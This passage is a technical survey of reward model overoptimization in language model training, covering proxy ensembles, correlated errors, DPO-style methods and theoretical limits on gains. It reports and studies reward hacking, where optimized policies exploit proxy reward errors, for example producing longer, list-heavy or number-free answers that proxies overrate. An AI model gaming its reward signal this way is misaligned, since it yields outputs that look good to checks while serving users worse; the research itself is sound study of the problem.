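### Five proxies and three ways to combine them

The policy and the proxies came from Pythia, a family of open language models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The gold model was AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model. It compared pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and the researchers made two versions of the dataset, one with clean labels and one with 25% of the labels flipped.

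Each ensemble consisted of five proxies of the same size, trained on the same data with different random seeds. The seed set the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples. The other layers started from the same pretrained model, so the proxies had a lot in common.

Coste and colleagues tried three ways of turning five scores into one:

- Mean: R = (R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + R₄ + R₅) / 5
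- Worst-case: R = the lowest of the five scores
- Uncertainty-weighted: R = mean − w × variance

The variance is the average squared difference between each score and the mean, and w sets how heavily disagreement counts against an answer. In this invented example, only answer A is good:

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Worst-case | Uncertainty-weighted (w = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
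| B | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 3.0 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| C | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.00 |

One proxy overrates B so badly that B beats A on the mean, but A ranks first under the other two rules. The choice of w matters, because at w = 0.1 B would score 1.12 and beat A again. Worst-case scoring has no w to choose, but a single proxy that underrates a good answer can give that answer a low score. None of the rules helps with C, which all five proxies overrate.

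### Gains over a single proxy of the same size

For best-of-n, Coste and colleagues sampled up to 12,500 answers per prompt, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats, which took about 700 GPU-hours. With 44-million-parameter proxies and clean labels, ensembles reached gold scores up to about 30% higher than the average single proxy. With noisy labels the gain was about 75%, although the paper's abstract gives 70%. Worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scoring showed no overoptimization, but averaging the ensemble's scores led to some when the labels were noisy.

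These percentages make the improvement look bigger than it was. The researchers also compared the selected answers prompt by prompt, and the uncertainty-weighted ensemble beat single proxies 57% of the time with clean labels and 58% with noisy ones. Since these win rates are close, the 75% probably comes more from the single proxies' lower score than from a greater advantage for the ensemble. The researchers also made the comparison at n = 12,500, after single proxies trained on noisy labels had begun to overoptimize. A developer who stopped sampling earlier would have gained less from an ensemble.

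The advantage did not shrink with larger proxies. When the proxies had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy, the uncertainty-weighted ensemble won 74% of best-of-n comparisons under noisy labels.

With PPO and no KL penalty, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scoring reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. A single proxy reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. With the small penalty and noisy labels, the ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their best even when the researchers extended training from 3,000 steps to 10,000.

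The researchers also tracked how much the five proxies disagreed during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew by about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the mean, but by only about 20% with uncertainty weighting. So the policy trained on the mean was producing more answers like B, which some proxies scored much higher than others did.

A few printed answers show what the gold scores don't capture. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, a policy trained with PPO against a single proxy kept repeating that Seattle-Tacoma was a major hub. The uncertainty-weighted policy wrote a more readable answer but placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is actually about 14 miles south.

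These results do not refute Gao's guess, because the LessWrong question kept the total number of parameters equal. Coste and colleagues compared five proxies with a single proxy the same size as each of them, so the ensemble had five times as many parameters. Their closest equal-parameter comparison would be five 7-million-parameter proxies against one with 44 million, but they do not discuss it. They argue that ensembles cost less, because a larger reward model requires a larger pretrained language model, which is expensive to produce, while fine-tuning several copies of an existing one is relatively cheap.

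An ensemble takes more compute than a single reward model, because every member has to score every answer. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues reduce the compute needed by giving one model several scoring layers and using the lowest of their scores.

### How well the replication matches the 2022 study

Coste and colleagues also reran parts of the original study with single proxies. They varied proxy size and the amount of training data for best-of-n, but only the amount of data for PPO. Larger proxies and more data again gave higher gold scores, and gold scores under PPO again rose and then fell. The gold model and the proxies came from different model families, whereas in the 2022 study they all used the GPT-3 architecture. Errors common to one family are therefore less likely to have produced the trends.

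The authors call their reproduction qualitative, and they do not test the formulas or report values for α and β. Their best-of-n plots use noisy labels because overoptimization was hard to see without them, whereas Gao and colleagues had seen it with clean labels. The difference may be because the replication stopped at 8.4 nats instead of 10, but the models and prompts were different too.

The KL values for PPO are also hard to compare between the studies, so the position of a PPO peak in one cannot be checked directly against the other. Coste and colleagues estimated KL as half the average squared log ratio between the two policies' probabilities. This estimate is less noisy than the average log ratio but accurate only when the policies differ slightly. In the earlier toy case with two equally likely answers, it is 0.12 nats for the 75/25 policy, close to the true 0.13. For a policy that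 always answers A, it is 0.24 nats instead of 0.69.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether validation loss, the reward model's loss on comparisons it has not seen, predicts robustness to optimization. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal losses are equally robust. In the replication, the 44-million-parameter proxy with the highest loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. But the replication compared five proxies of the same size, trained on the same data, whose losses barely differed. The 2022 comparison covered many sizes and amounts of data, and most of its points were averages over several seeds. Loss could therefore predict the average robustness of a type of reward model without predicting which copies will fail. A developer usually has only one copy, so a low validation loss gives little assurance that it will be robust.

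The results on the KL penalty are easier to reconcile. The 2022 study compared policies at the same KL and found a penalty no better than early stopping. Coste and colleagues compared final scores after a fixed number of steps, and in that comparison anything that limits how far the policy moves can prevent a late decline. For a single proxy, a coefficient of 0.2 prevented the decline but gave a lower final score than 0.01, as one would expect if the stronger penalty stopped the policy well before its peak.

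The difference between 0.01 and 0.2 shows that ensembles needed a smaller penalty, but, as with AlpacaFarm, the exact values don't carry over to other projects. For example, Wolf and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.0001 in later experiments with the same gold model.

### Five models with different pretraining

Coste and colleagues' proxies all started from the same pretrained model, so they may have shared many of its errors. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research tested how much this matters. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. An ensemble could contain five models with different pretraining, or five that differed only in fine-tuning, like those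 of Coste and colleagues.

The reward models learned from human labels instead of a gold model's. The main tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. A larger T5 model trained on the same preference data evaluated the results, as did PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on that data.

The 25 models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. The 3-billion-parameter versions predicted human preferences between summaries with 71.4% accuracy and a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. The models differed much more when choosing the best of many answers. Two models with the same pretraining picked the same summary out of 16 about 57% of the time, compared with only 40% for two models with different pretraining.

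Models with the same pretraining were also worse at detecting each other's errors. When one 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choice an average score of 2.88. Models with the same pretraining gave 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave 2.35, so those with the same pretraining revealed less than half as much overrating. Eisenstein and colleagues note that Bai and colleagues' earlier test may therefore have understated the problem, because it used two reward models with the same pretraining to check each other.

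Ensembles did better when their models differed in pretraining, not just in fine-tuning. Each ensemble used the mean score of five 3-billion-parameter reward models to choose among 64 summaries. The chosen summaries beat the starting policy's 90.0% of the time when the models differed in pretraining, and 87.3% when they differed only in fine-tuning. Summaries chosen by a single model won 85.3% of the time.

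Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean was usually the best way to combine scores, or close to it. The minimum generally did worse. More cautious rules did slightly better than the mean only with the smaller models on the summarization task. This may explain why caution made more difference in the experiments by Coste and colleagues, whose small proxies disagreed a lot when the labels were noisy.

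Cautious rules also have a weakness because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary and can vary from prompt to prompt. One model may score every answer to a prompt two points higher than another does. This shifts the mean score of every answer equally, so their ranking by mean doesn't change, but it can change which model gives the lowest score. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the training loss that pulls the scores of the two answers in each pair toward a sum of zero.

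### A closer test of Gao's guess

The results of Eisenstein and colleagues also let us compare an ensemble of five small reward models with one larger model, though they do not highlight this comparison. The table gives best-of-n win rates against the starting policy, where an ensemble's score is the mean of its members' scores.

| Task and size of the five models | Five, same pretraining | Five, different pretraining | One larger model |
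|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 70.0% | 72.1% | 79.2% (770 million) |
| Summaries, 770 million | 81.4% | 85.0% | 85.3% (3 billion) |
| Assistant, 220 million | 74.1% | 75.2% | 75.9% (770 million) |
| Assistant, 770 million | 77.6% | 79.2% | 77.9% (3 billion) |

The five small models have more parameters in total than the single larger one, which slightly favors the ensembles, but ensembles with the same pretraining lost all four comparisons, the last by very little. They also lost all four under reinforcement learning when each method was judged by its best result. This supports Gao's guess about naive ensembles, though "a lot worse" is accurate only for the smallest models on summaries.

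Pretraining each model differently narrowed the gap and sometimes closed it. An ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models with different pretraining did better than one 3-billion-parameter model on both tasks under reinforcement learning. But few developers could afford to pretrain five language models just to build a reward model.

This tests the LessWrong question only approximately, since that question involved ten models and a tenfold difference in size. The judge was also from the same family as the reward models and was trained on the same data, so its scores may have favored the larger ones because they were more similar to it.

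### Mistakes that every member makes

Even ensembles whose members had different pretraining only reduced overoptimization. With 220-million-parameter reward models on the summarization task, lowering the KL penalty coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01 reduced the judge's average score from −0.40 to −1.78 for single models and from −0.37 to −0.82 for these ensembles. At larger sizes, the ensembles' scores no longer declined under the T5 judge, though evaluation by PaLM 2 showed more overoptimization than the T5 judge did.

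Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at how the optimized answers had changed:

- About 8% of the assistant answers in the training data were lists, with little difference between preferred and rejected answers. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, the share was about half.
- Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long and copied longer passages from the original.
- On a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. A summary with fewer specific claims has fewer chances to contradict its source.

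In each case the members broadly agreed that these changes were improvements. As with answer C in the invented example, neither taking the minimum nor penalizing disagreement helps. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that an ensemble can express uncertainty about close decisions, but that its members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction on answers far from their training data. This fits the 2022 preprint's account of extremal Goodhart, and it means that agreement among reward models is weakest as evidence on the unfamiliar answers that optimization tends to produce.

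Eisenstein and colleagues describe their conclusions as more negative than those of Coste and colleagues. One likely reason is that the labels contained different kinds of errors. Random flips don't favor any particular kind of bad answer, but human labelers can share a preference for longer or neater-looking ones, and every reward model trained on their choices may learn it. Another difference is that Coste and colleagues recorded scores during a single reinforcement learning run, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each strength of the KL penalty.

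### When averaging removes errors

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem that covers both outcomes. The theorem treats each reward model as an independent draw from a training process. Each model has its own errors, but the process also has an average reward model, which is the average of infinitely many draws.

The theorem concerns the policy that best balances the ensemble's mean score against a KL penalty. As the number of reward models n grows, the true quality of this policy approaches that of a policy optimized against the average reward model. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many models. This limit is the best possible result if the average reward model equals the gold model, but if the average is biased, adding more models does not remove the bias.

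The proof first shows that the mean of n independent scores typically differs from its long-run average by an amount proportional to 1/√n. It then shows that a small change in the reward changes the optimal policy's true quality by at most a constant multiple of that change.

This constant can be very large when the KL penalty is weak. If scores lie between −1 and 1, the paper's worst-case value is 7.4 for a penalty coefficient of 1, but about 4.9 billion for a coefficient of 0.1. The theorem therefore shows what an ensemble approaches, but not how many reward models a developer would need. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not run new experiments on ensembles.

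The theorem also helps explain why different pretraining matters. If all members start from one pretrained model, that model's errors remain in their average. Varying the pretraining allows some of these errors to cancel. Errors from the preference data remain in both cases, since every member learns from the same comparisons.

Real ensembles fall between fully independent and fully shared errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for this case. If J judges have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation ρ, the error of their mean has variance

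σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

The expected disagreement among them, measured by the variance of their scores, is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J, provided that no judge scores a whole prompt higher or lower than the others do. With five judges and σ² = 1, this gives:

| Correlation of errors | Error variance of the mean | Disagreement | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
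| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

When reward models' errors are highly correlated, their scores tend to agree, and averaging them is hardly better than using one model. This is a problem for uncertainty-weighted scoring, because the penalty for disagreement is smallest when the shared error is largest. Adding more models does not solve it. At a correlation of 0.5, even infinitely many are only as good as two independent ones. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four real reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That estimate may be slightly low, because they measured errors against another learned model, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by all four.

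Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone cannot reveal an error shared by all the judges. An answer that every judge scores at 2 could be worth 2, or it could be worth 1 and overrated by all of them. Only outside evidence, such as a human check or a verified solution, can distinguish the two cases. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) proposes using a small number of answers of known quality to set how much weight each model in a pool gets.

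### Later tests

Afrin and Shihab tested several ways of combining five judges on grade-school math problems, where a program can check the answer. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 test problems. The plain mean selected a correct solution for 12 problems. The minimum, a penalty on disagreement and a weighting based on correlations each selected 13, and the best single judge selected 9. None of these differences from the mean was statistically reliable, but the five judges together beat the average single judge by 2.8 percentage points. Only 3% of the model's solutions were correct, which left little room for the methods to differ.

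Tests with reinforcement learning have been less favorable to ensembles than the first results. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used AlpacaFarm's data with a newer gold model based on Llama 3, and found that policies trained with worst-case scoring still overoptimized. The paper promotes a competing method, but its result agrees with Coste and colleagues' finding that worst-case scoring was not enough to prevent overoptimization in PPO without a KL penalty.

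Coste and colleagues had left open whether ensembles would also help when developers keep retraining the reward model on new comparisons. Wolf and colleagues tested this by combining the reward models from successive rounds. With 70-million-parameter proxies, averaging the models' scores worked no better than using only the latest model. Both averaging and worst-case scoring improved substantially with 160-million-parameter proxies. By the fourth round, they came close to the most effective method, which trained one reward model on all the comparisons collected so far.

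*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) replaced a single language model judge with several and trained a policy on math problems. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still rose and then fell while the ensemble's reward kept increasing.

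## The curves applied to direct preference methods

Ensembles and KL penalties keep the design of RLHF, in which a policy trains against a separate reward model. Direct preference methods train the policy directly on preference comparisons, so there is no separate score for it to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether such policies overoptimize anyway and fitted the 2022 reinforcement learning curve to the results. The policies' answers got better and then worse, but the evidence that their quality follows the 2022 curve is much weaker.

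### How DPO does without a reward model

The best-known direct preference method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Its derivation starts from the rule that Luo and colleagues applied to robots, which describes the policy that best balances reward against a KL penalty:

P(answer) = Q(answer) × e^(r/λ) / Z

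Here Q is the probability under the initial policy, r is the reward, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing Z for a language model is impractical, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the equation can also be solved for the reward:

r = λ ln(P/Q) + λ ln Z

Z is the same for every answer to a given prompt, and the usual formula for human choices depends only on the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels. Substituting this expression into the reward model's training loss gives the DPO loss. For a pair in which people preferred A to B, it is

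loss = −ln σ( λ ln(P(A)/Q(A)) − λ ln(P(B)/Q(B)) )

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Researchers call λ ln(P/Q) the implicit reward. The policy acts as its own reward model, since raising an answer's implicit reward means making that answer more likely. Training only requires computing the probabilities of answers already in the dataset. The policy generates no new answers during training, and no step searches for answers that a reward model overrates.

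A small λ lets the policy move much further from its starting point. Suppose λ is 0.1, and the policy has become twice as likely to write A and half as likely to write B. The implicit rewards then give a 53% chance that a person prefers A, and the loss is 0.63. To raise that chance to 88%, the policy would have to shift the odds between the two answers by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million. This is a large change, even though it is a factor of only 1.28 per word when spread over two summaries of 40 words each. With λ = 0.5, a factor of 55 would be enough.

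The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other. If A became half as likely and B an eighth as likely, the loss would again be 0.63. The probability taken from A and B would go to other answers, and the loss does not depend on whether those are good. *Direct Preference Optimization* already raised the question of how overoptimization might appear in this method.

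### The 2024 experiment

Gao and colleagues plotted a proxy score that kept rising while the gold score fell. Direct preference methods have no separate proxy score, and Rafailov and colleagues call reward hacking "not well-defined" for these methods. They looked instead for a decline in quality as KL increased. They presented the work at an ICML workshop in 2024 and then at the main NeurIPS conference that year.

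| | 2022 study, reinforcement learning | 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| Source of preference labels | Gold reward model | People |
| Proxy | Separate reward model | Implicit reward of the policy itself |
| Answers used to train the policy | New ones from the policy | A fixed set of pairs |
| Measure of quality | Average gold score | Win rate against the dataset's summaries, with GPT-4 as judge |
| How KL varied | Length of training | Seven values of λ, and checkpoints during training |

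Rafailov and colleagues used 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts from the project by Stiennon and colleagues. For the policies, they trained Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, first to imitate summaries and then on the pairs for one pass. They measured quality and KL on 256 held-out posts at four points during training and at the end.

They tested three methods, which differ in how they treat the margin, meaning the gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers:

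- DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, though more and more slowly.
- IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) uses (margin − 1)², so a margin above 1 increases the loss.
- SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration) uses 1 − margin until the margin reaches 1, and zero after that.

With three methods, three model sizes and seven values of λ, there were 63 training runs.

### Decline within one pass through the data

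Win rates rose and then fell with KL for all three methods. Most runs with a weak penalty did best after training on a quarter of the data, or about 23,000 pairs, and got worse as training continued and KL grew. The decline therefore did not require training on the same pairs repeatedly.

The smallest model reached much higher KL than the larger ones at the same settings and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimization, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. IPO also generally kept KL lower than the other two methods did.

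The effect of model size may come from the implicit reward model, which grows with the policy in a direct preference method. In the 2022 study, Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy reward models reduce overoptimization. Their finding that a larger policy overoptimized about as much as a smaller one seems to conflict with the effect seen here, but both policies in that experiment trained against the same proxy.

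Longer answers explained only part of the decline. A version of DPO that corrects for length still overoptimized, possibly more than the standard version. Rafailov and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in implicit reward could be explained by length. Length explained more of it in the smallest model and in policies with a stronger KL penalty. They suggest that models rely more on simple features when they have limited capacity or are kept close to the reference model.

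A developer can't detect the decline by checking how often the implicit reward picks the preferred answer in a pair. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had almost no relationship to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relationship, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The training loss was no more informative. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and Locatelli (2024) propose two other warning signs, based on the policy's most likely next tokens (words or parts of words). One is a fall in entropy, meaning the policy spreads its probability less evenly among those tokens. The other is a fall in their combined probability.

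### How well the 2022 curve fits

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β ln d), using the GPT-4 win rate as R and keeping d as the square root of KL. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as the 2022 formula.

This weakens the case for a shared law, because the 2022 formula for best-of-n, R = d(α − βd), is a quadratic in d. The 2024 data can't show whether direct preference methods behave more like reinforcement learning or like best-of-n. They show that quality rises and then falls smoothly as d increases, which many formulas could describe. The paper also reports no test of the curve on new data, such as the one the best-of-n formula passed in 2022.

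The measurements were too noisy to distinguish similar curves. A win rate near 50% on 256 posts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Rafailov and colleagues also ran each setting only once, because they used their limited budget to cover more settings.

Replacing the gold score with a win rate causes further problems. The 2022 curve starts at zero because Gao and colleagues shifted the scores so that the initial policy averaged zero. In the 2024 study, the initial policy could already win some comparisons, but the printed formula has no constant term, so it gives a win rate of 0% at d = 0. The formula also gives negative win rates at very high d.

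Win rates also compress large differences in quality. Under the usual formula for human choices, the first point of reward lead over a rival answer adds 23 percentage points to the win rate, but the fourth adds only 3. If the reward followed the 2022 curve exactly, the win rate would follow a flatter curve with different coefficients. The distortion is small for win rates between about 25% and 75%, where the win rate rises almost linearly with the reward lead. The peak should also stay in roughly the same place, since better answers normally win more often. But α and β values fitted to win rates are not comparable with those from 2022.

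The coefficients also have a less definite meaning. Each reinforcement learning curve in 2022 described policies trained against one fixed proxy. The 2024 curves combine runs with different values of λ, and each run learns its own implicit reward. There is no reason to expect these rewards to agree after one pass through 92,000 pairs. With unlimited data and training they could in principle agree, and λ would then control only how far the policy followed them.

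The judge is another possible source of error. Humans labeled the preference data and GPT-4 judged the results, whereas in the 2022 study the same judge did both. A policy could therefore appear to get worse because it had learned a real human preference that GPT-4 did not share.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) largely removed this last doubt. They used a gold reward model both to label pairs of Reddit summaries and to judge the policies, which were based on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. In averages of three runs per setting with λ = 0.01, DPO and several variants peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. They also fitted the 2022 curve to win rates, so their experiment supports the decline but does not test the formula on average gold scores.

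### Why the policies get worse

Rafailov and colleagues argue that preference data leave the policy under-constrained. A dataset covers a tiny fraction of the possible answers to a prompt, and the loss compares only the answers in each pair. Many policies can therefore have the same loss, including some that mostly produce answers absent from the data.

Their simplest example has three possible answers, A, B and C, and two contradictory labels, one for A over B and one for B over A. If the initial policy gives A and B equal probability, any policy that keeps those probabilities equal minimizes the DPO loss. Such a policy could split its answers evenly between A and B, or almost always answer C, which nobody has evaluated.

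A small artificial task tested whether training actually finds policies that favor sequences outside the data. A network chose one of three actions at each step and learned from three demonstrations and a single preference between two sequences. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the data, often to just a few of them. The preferred sequence could itself become less likely. Results for DPO varied a lot between repeated runs, as expected if the loss has many solutions. However, one preference is extremely little data, and the experiment does not show how much of the decline in real language models comes from probability moving outside the data.

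A fall in the probability of preferred answers is not always harmful. The initial policy had learned to imitate preferred summaries, so almost any change to it made those summaries less likely. In the language model experiments, win rates improved at first as this probability fell, and declined only after it fell further.

The paper's appendix gives a related explanation for the effect of λ. DPO can be seen as estimating the value of each possible next token, including tokens that never appear at that point in the data. When λ is large, the estimate is close to an average over what the initial policy would write next. As λ shrinks, the estimate approaches the value of the single best-looking continuation, so one overrated token can have a large effect.

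This account resembles extremal Goodhart in the 2022 preprint. In both, overoptimization comes from answers unlike those in the training data. PPO reaches such answers by optimizing for a high proxy score, while DPO can make them more likely as a side effect of making answers like those in the training data less likely.

### A stronger penalty

If the trouble comes from drifting too far, one solution is a penalty that restrains the policy more effectively. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is too weak for this and add the chi-squared divergence:

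χ² = ½ Σ Q(answer) × ( P(answer)/Q(answer) − 1 )²

The KL and chi-squared divergences differ most when a rare answer becomes common. If training raises an answer's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, the KL divergence is only 2.8 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is 125. The initial policy would rarely have produced that answer, so the preference data probably contain little information about it.

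χPO replaces ln(P/Q) in the DPO loss with P/Q + ln(P/Q). For rewards between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty can multiply an answer's probability by up to about 22,000. Under the combined penalty, the limit is around 11, up to a constant factor.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a choice among four answers. A safe answer has a true reward of 0.5 and makes up half of the initial policy's output. A rare good answer has a reward of 1, and a rare bad answer has a reward of 0. In a version with ten comparisons, each rare answer has an initial probability of 5%, and there is a 12% chance that neither appears in the data. Training then cannot tell them apart and may swap their rewards. If it does, with λ = 0.1, the DPO policy gives the bad answer 94% of the time. The χPO policy gives the bad answer 26% of the time and the safe answer 72%.

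They also prove that χPO can compete with any policy whose answers the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. DPO has no such guarantee. The proof works because chi-squared divergence limits how much a reward model's error can grow when the policy changes.

In an experiment on Reddit summaries, Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with both methods, and GPT-4o compared the results with a baseline:

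| λ | Passes through the data | DPO win rate | χPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

At their best settings, the two methods did equally well within the margin of error, but a bad setting hurts χPO much less. Part of this advantage comes from comparing the methods at the same λ, where χPO applies a stronger penalty and keeps the policy closer to its starting point. χPO did not remove overoptimization completely, since its win rate fell to 48% after four passes at λ = 0.05.

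Of the earlier remedies Nguyen and colleagues tested, only χPO avoided overoptimization at λ = 0.01. Correcting for length did not prevent it, nor did adding a term that trains the policy to imitate good answers. But at an ordinary setting, on conversations from Anthropic's dataset, GPT-4 preferred χPO's answers to the dataset's preferred answers in 67% of comparisons, compared with 71% for plain DPO.

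Their own method weights each pair of answers by how likely the current policy is to write them, relative to the initial policy. As the policy moves away from the answers in the data, the weights shrink and training slows. In the summarization experiment with a weak penalty, the policy settled at d ≈ 5.5, or about 30 nats, without anyone choosing when to stop. On the Anthropic conversations, the method's win rate was 74%.

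The guarantee for χPO also requires that the answers in the dataset came from the initial policy. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, point out that this is often false. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, contains answers from many models, including GPT-4. Their method trains several copies of a policy on separate parts of the data. The copy that gives an answer the lowest adjusted probability determines how often the combined policy writes it. This is a version of worst-case scoring that uses an ensemble of policies instead of reward models. The method improved on DPO for models with 7 billion to 34 billion parameters, but its guarantee covers only a simplified setting with a finite list of prompts and answers. Exact sampling from the combined policy also takes longer when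 the copies disagree.

### Direct comparisons with reinforcement learning

The 2024 experiment did not include reinforcement learning, so its claim that direct preference methods degrade in a similar way relied on earlier results. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), from Google DeepMind, compared training on a policy's new answers with training on fixed data and found that new answers worked clearly better. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the fixed data could convincingly explain the gap by itself. Policies trained on fixed data were better at telling which of two answers was preferred, but worse at writing answers. This fits the finding that the accuracy of the implicit reward is a poor guide to answer quality, but it suggests that poor coverage is only part of the explanation.

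*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) found a similar pattern in a small test that trained models to produce audio settings in a required format. Models trained with DPO often broke the format when λ was low. Models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains on the model's new answers, always followed it, even without a KL penalty. Correct formatting is much easier to check than the quality of a summary, so this result concerns stability more than overoptimization of human preferences.

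He, Guo and colleagues (2026) challenge the parallel most directly in *Ultra-DPO*. They used DPO and RLHF (with GRPO) to train policies on Anthropic's conversations. DPO's win rate against the initial policy peaked and then declined, while its accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving. In the RLHF run, the reward model's score and the win rate both rose throughout. At low KL, before its win rate began to decline, DPO had a higher win rate than RLHF at the same KL.

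He and colleagues had predicted a failure for each method, and they write in their introduction that the experiments verified both predictions, but they observed only DPO's failure. They note that errors in the reward model could have limited the gains from RLHF without causing an outright decline. A longer RLHF run might also have shown a decline, since gold scores in the 2022 reinforcement learning experiments rose over a wide range of KL before they fell.

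## Later attempts to derive, test and extend the curves

Gao and colleagues chose their two curves because they fitted the data, but suspected deeper theoretical reasons for them. Theorists have since explained why scores rise roughly in proportion to d, and which kinds of proxy error make them fall again. Nobody appears to have derived the parabola for best-of-n or the logarithm for reinforcement learning.

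### The most that any policy can gain

Suppose the scores of the initial policy's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. No policy within a KL divergence of K nats can then raise the average score by more than

gain ≤ σ√(2K)

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved this for any score whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. The proof starts from a general inequality, which holds for any function f of the answers:

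average of f under the new policy ≤ K + ln( average of e^f under the initial policy )

A policy can raise the average of f only by making answers with a high f more common, and that costs KL. Now let f be t × (score − initial average), where t is any positive number. For normal scores the last term equals t²σ²/2, and dividing everything by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

Since this is true for every t, the tightest limit comes from the t that minimizes the right side, t = √(2K)/σ, which gives σ√(2K). If σ = 1 and K = 8, then t is 4, both terms equal 2, and the limit is 4 standard deviations. Doubling the gain to 8 would require at least 32 nats.

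Because d = √K, the limit plotted against d is a straight line with a slope of 1.41σ. The scores of any method that stays at a constant fraction of the limit also form a straight line, as the proxy scores in the 2022 study roughly did. Mroueh points out that no algorithm can exceed the limit. Larger gains are possible only if the score has heavier tails under the initial policy.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues replaced the limit with an exact formula that works for any distribution of scores, and compared it with real methods on a safety task and a summarization task. Best-of-n came close to the best possible result, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short. Their work also covers the case that matters for overoptimization, in which a policy optimizes the proxy and someone else measures the gold score. For the policy that best balances proxy score against a KL penalty with coefficient λ,

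gold gain = Cov( gold score, e^(proxy score/λ) / Z )

The covariance is over the initial policy's answers to one prompt, and Z is the average of e^(proxy score/λ). The ideal policy's whole gold curve therefore depends on how the proxy and gold scores vary together before any optimization. If they are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the formula reduces to √2 × ρσd, where σ is the standard deviation of the gold score. This is the 2022 curve with α = √2 × ρσ and β = 0. An α of 0.7 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.5 if σ is 1. The curve can fall only if the two scores are related in some other way.

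The limit also confirms that the reinforcement learning curve can't be exactly right near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. This hardly matters in practice, because with the invented coefficients used earlier (α = 0.45, β = 0.15), the curve exceeds the limit only when d is below 0.0016.

### Adding the number of comparisons

The 2022 study varied the amount of training data as well as the size of the proxy, but Gao and colleagues found no clean pattern in how α and β changed with it. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed one. Their limit on the gain includes M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy:

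gain ≤ σ√( 2 × min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

Here p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Ignoring constants, the gain grows like √min(log M, K), where M is the amount of data and K is the KL budget.

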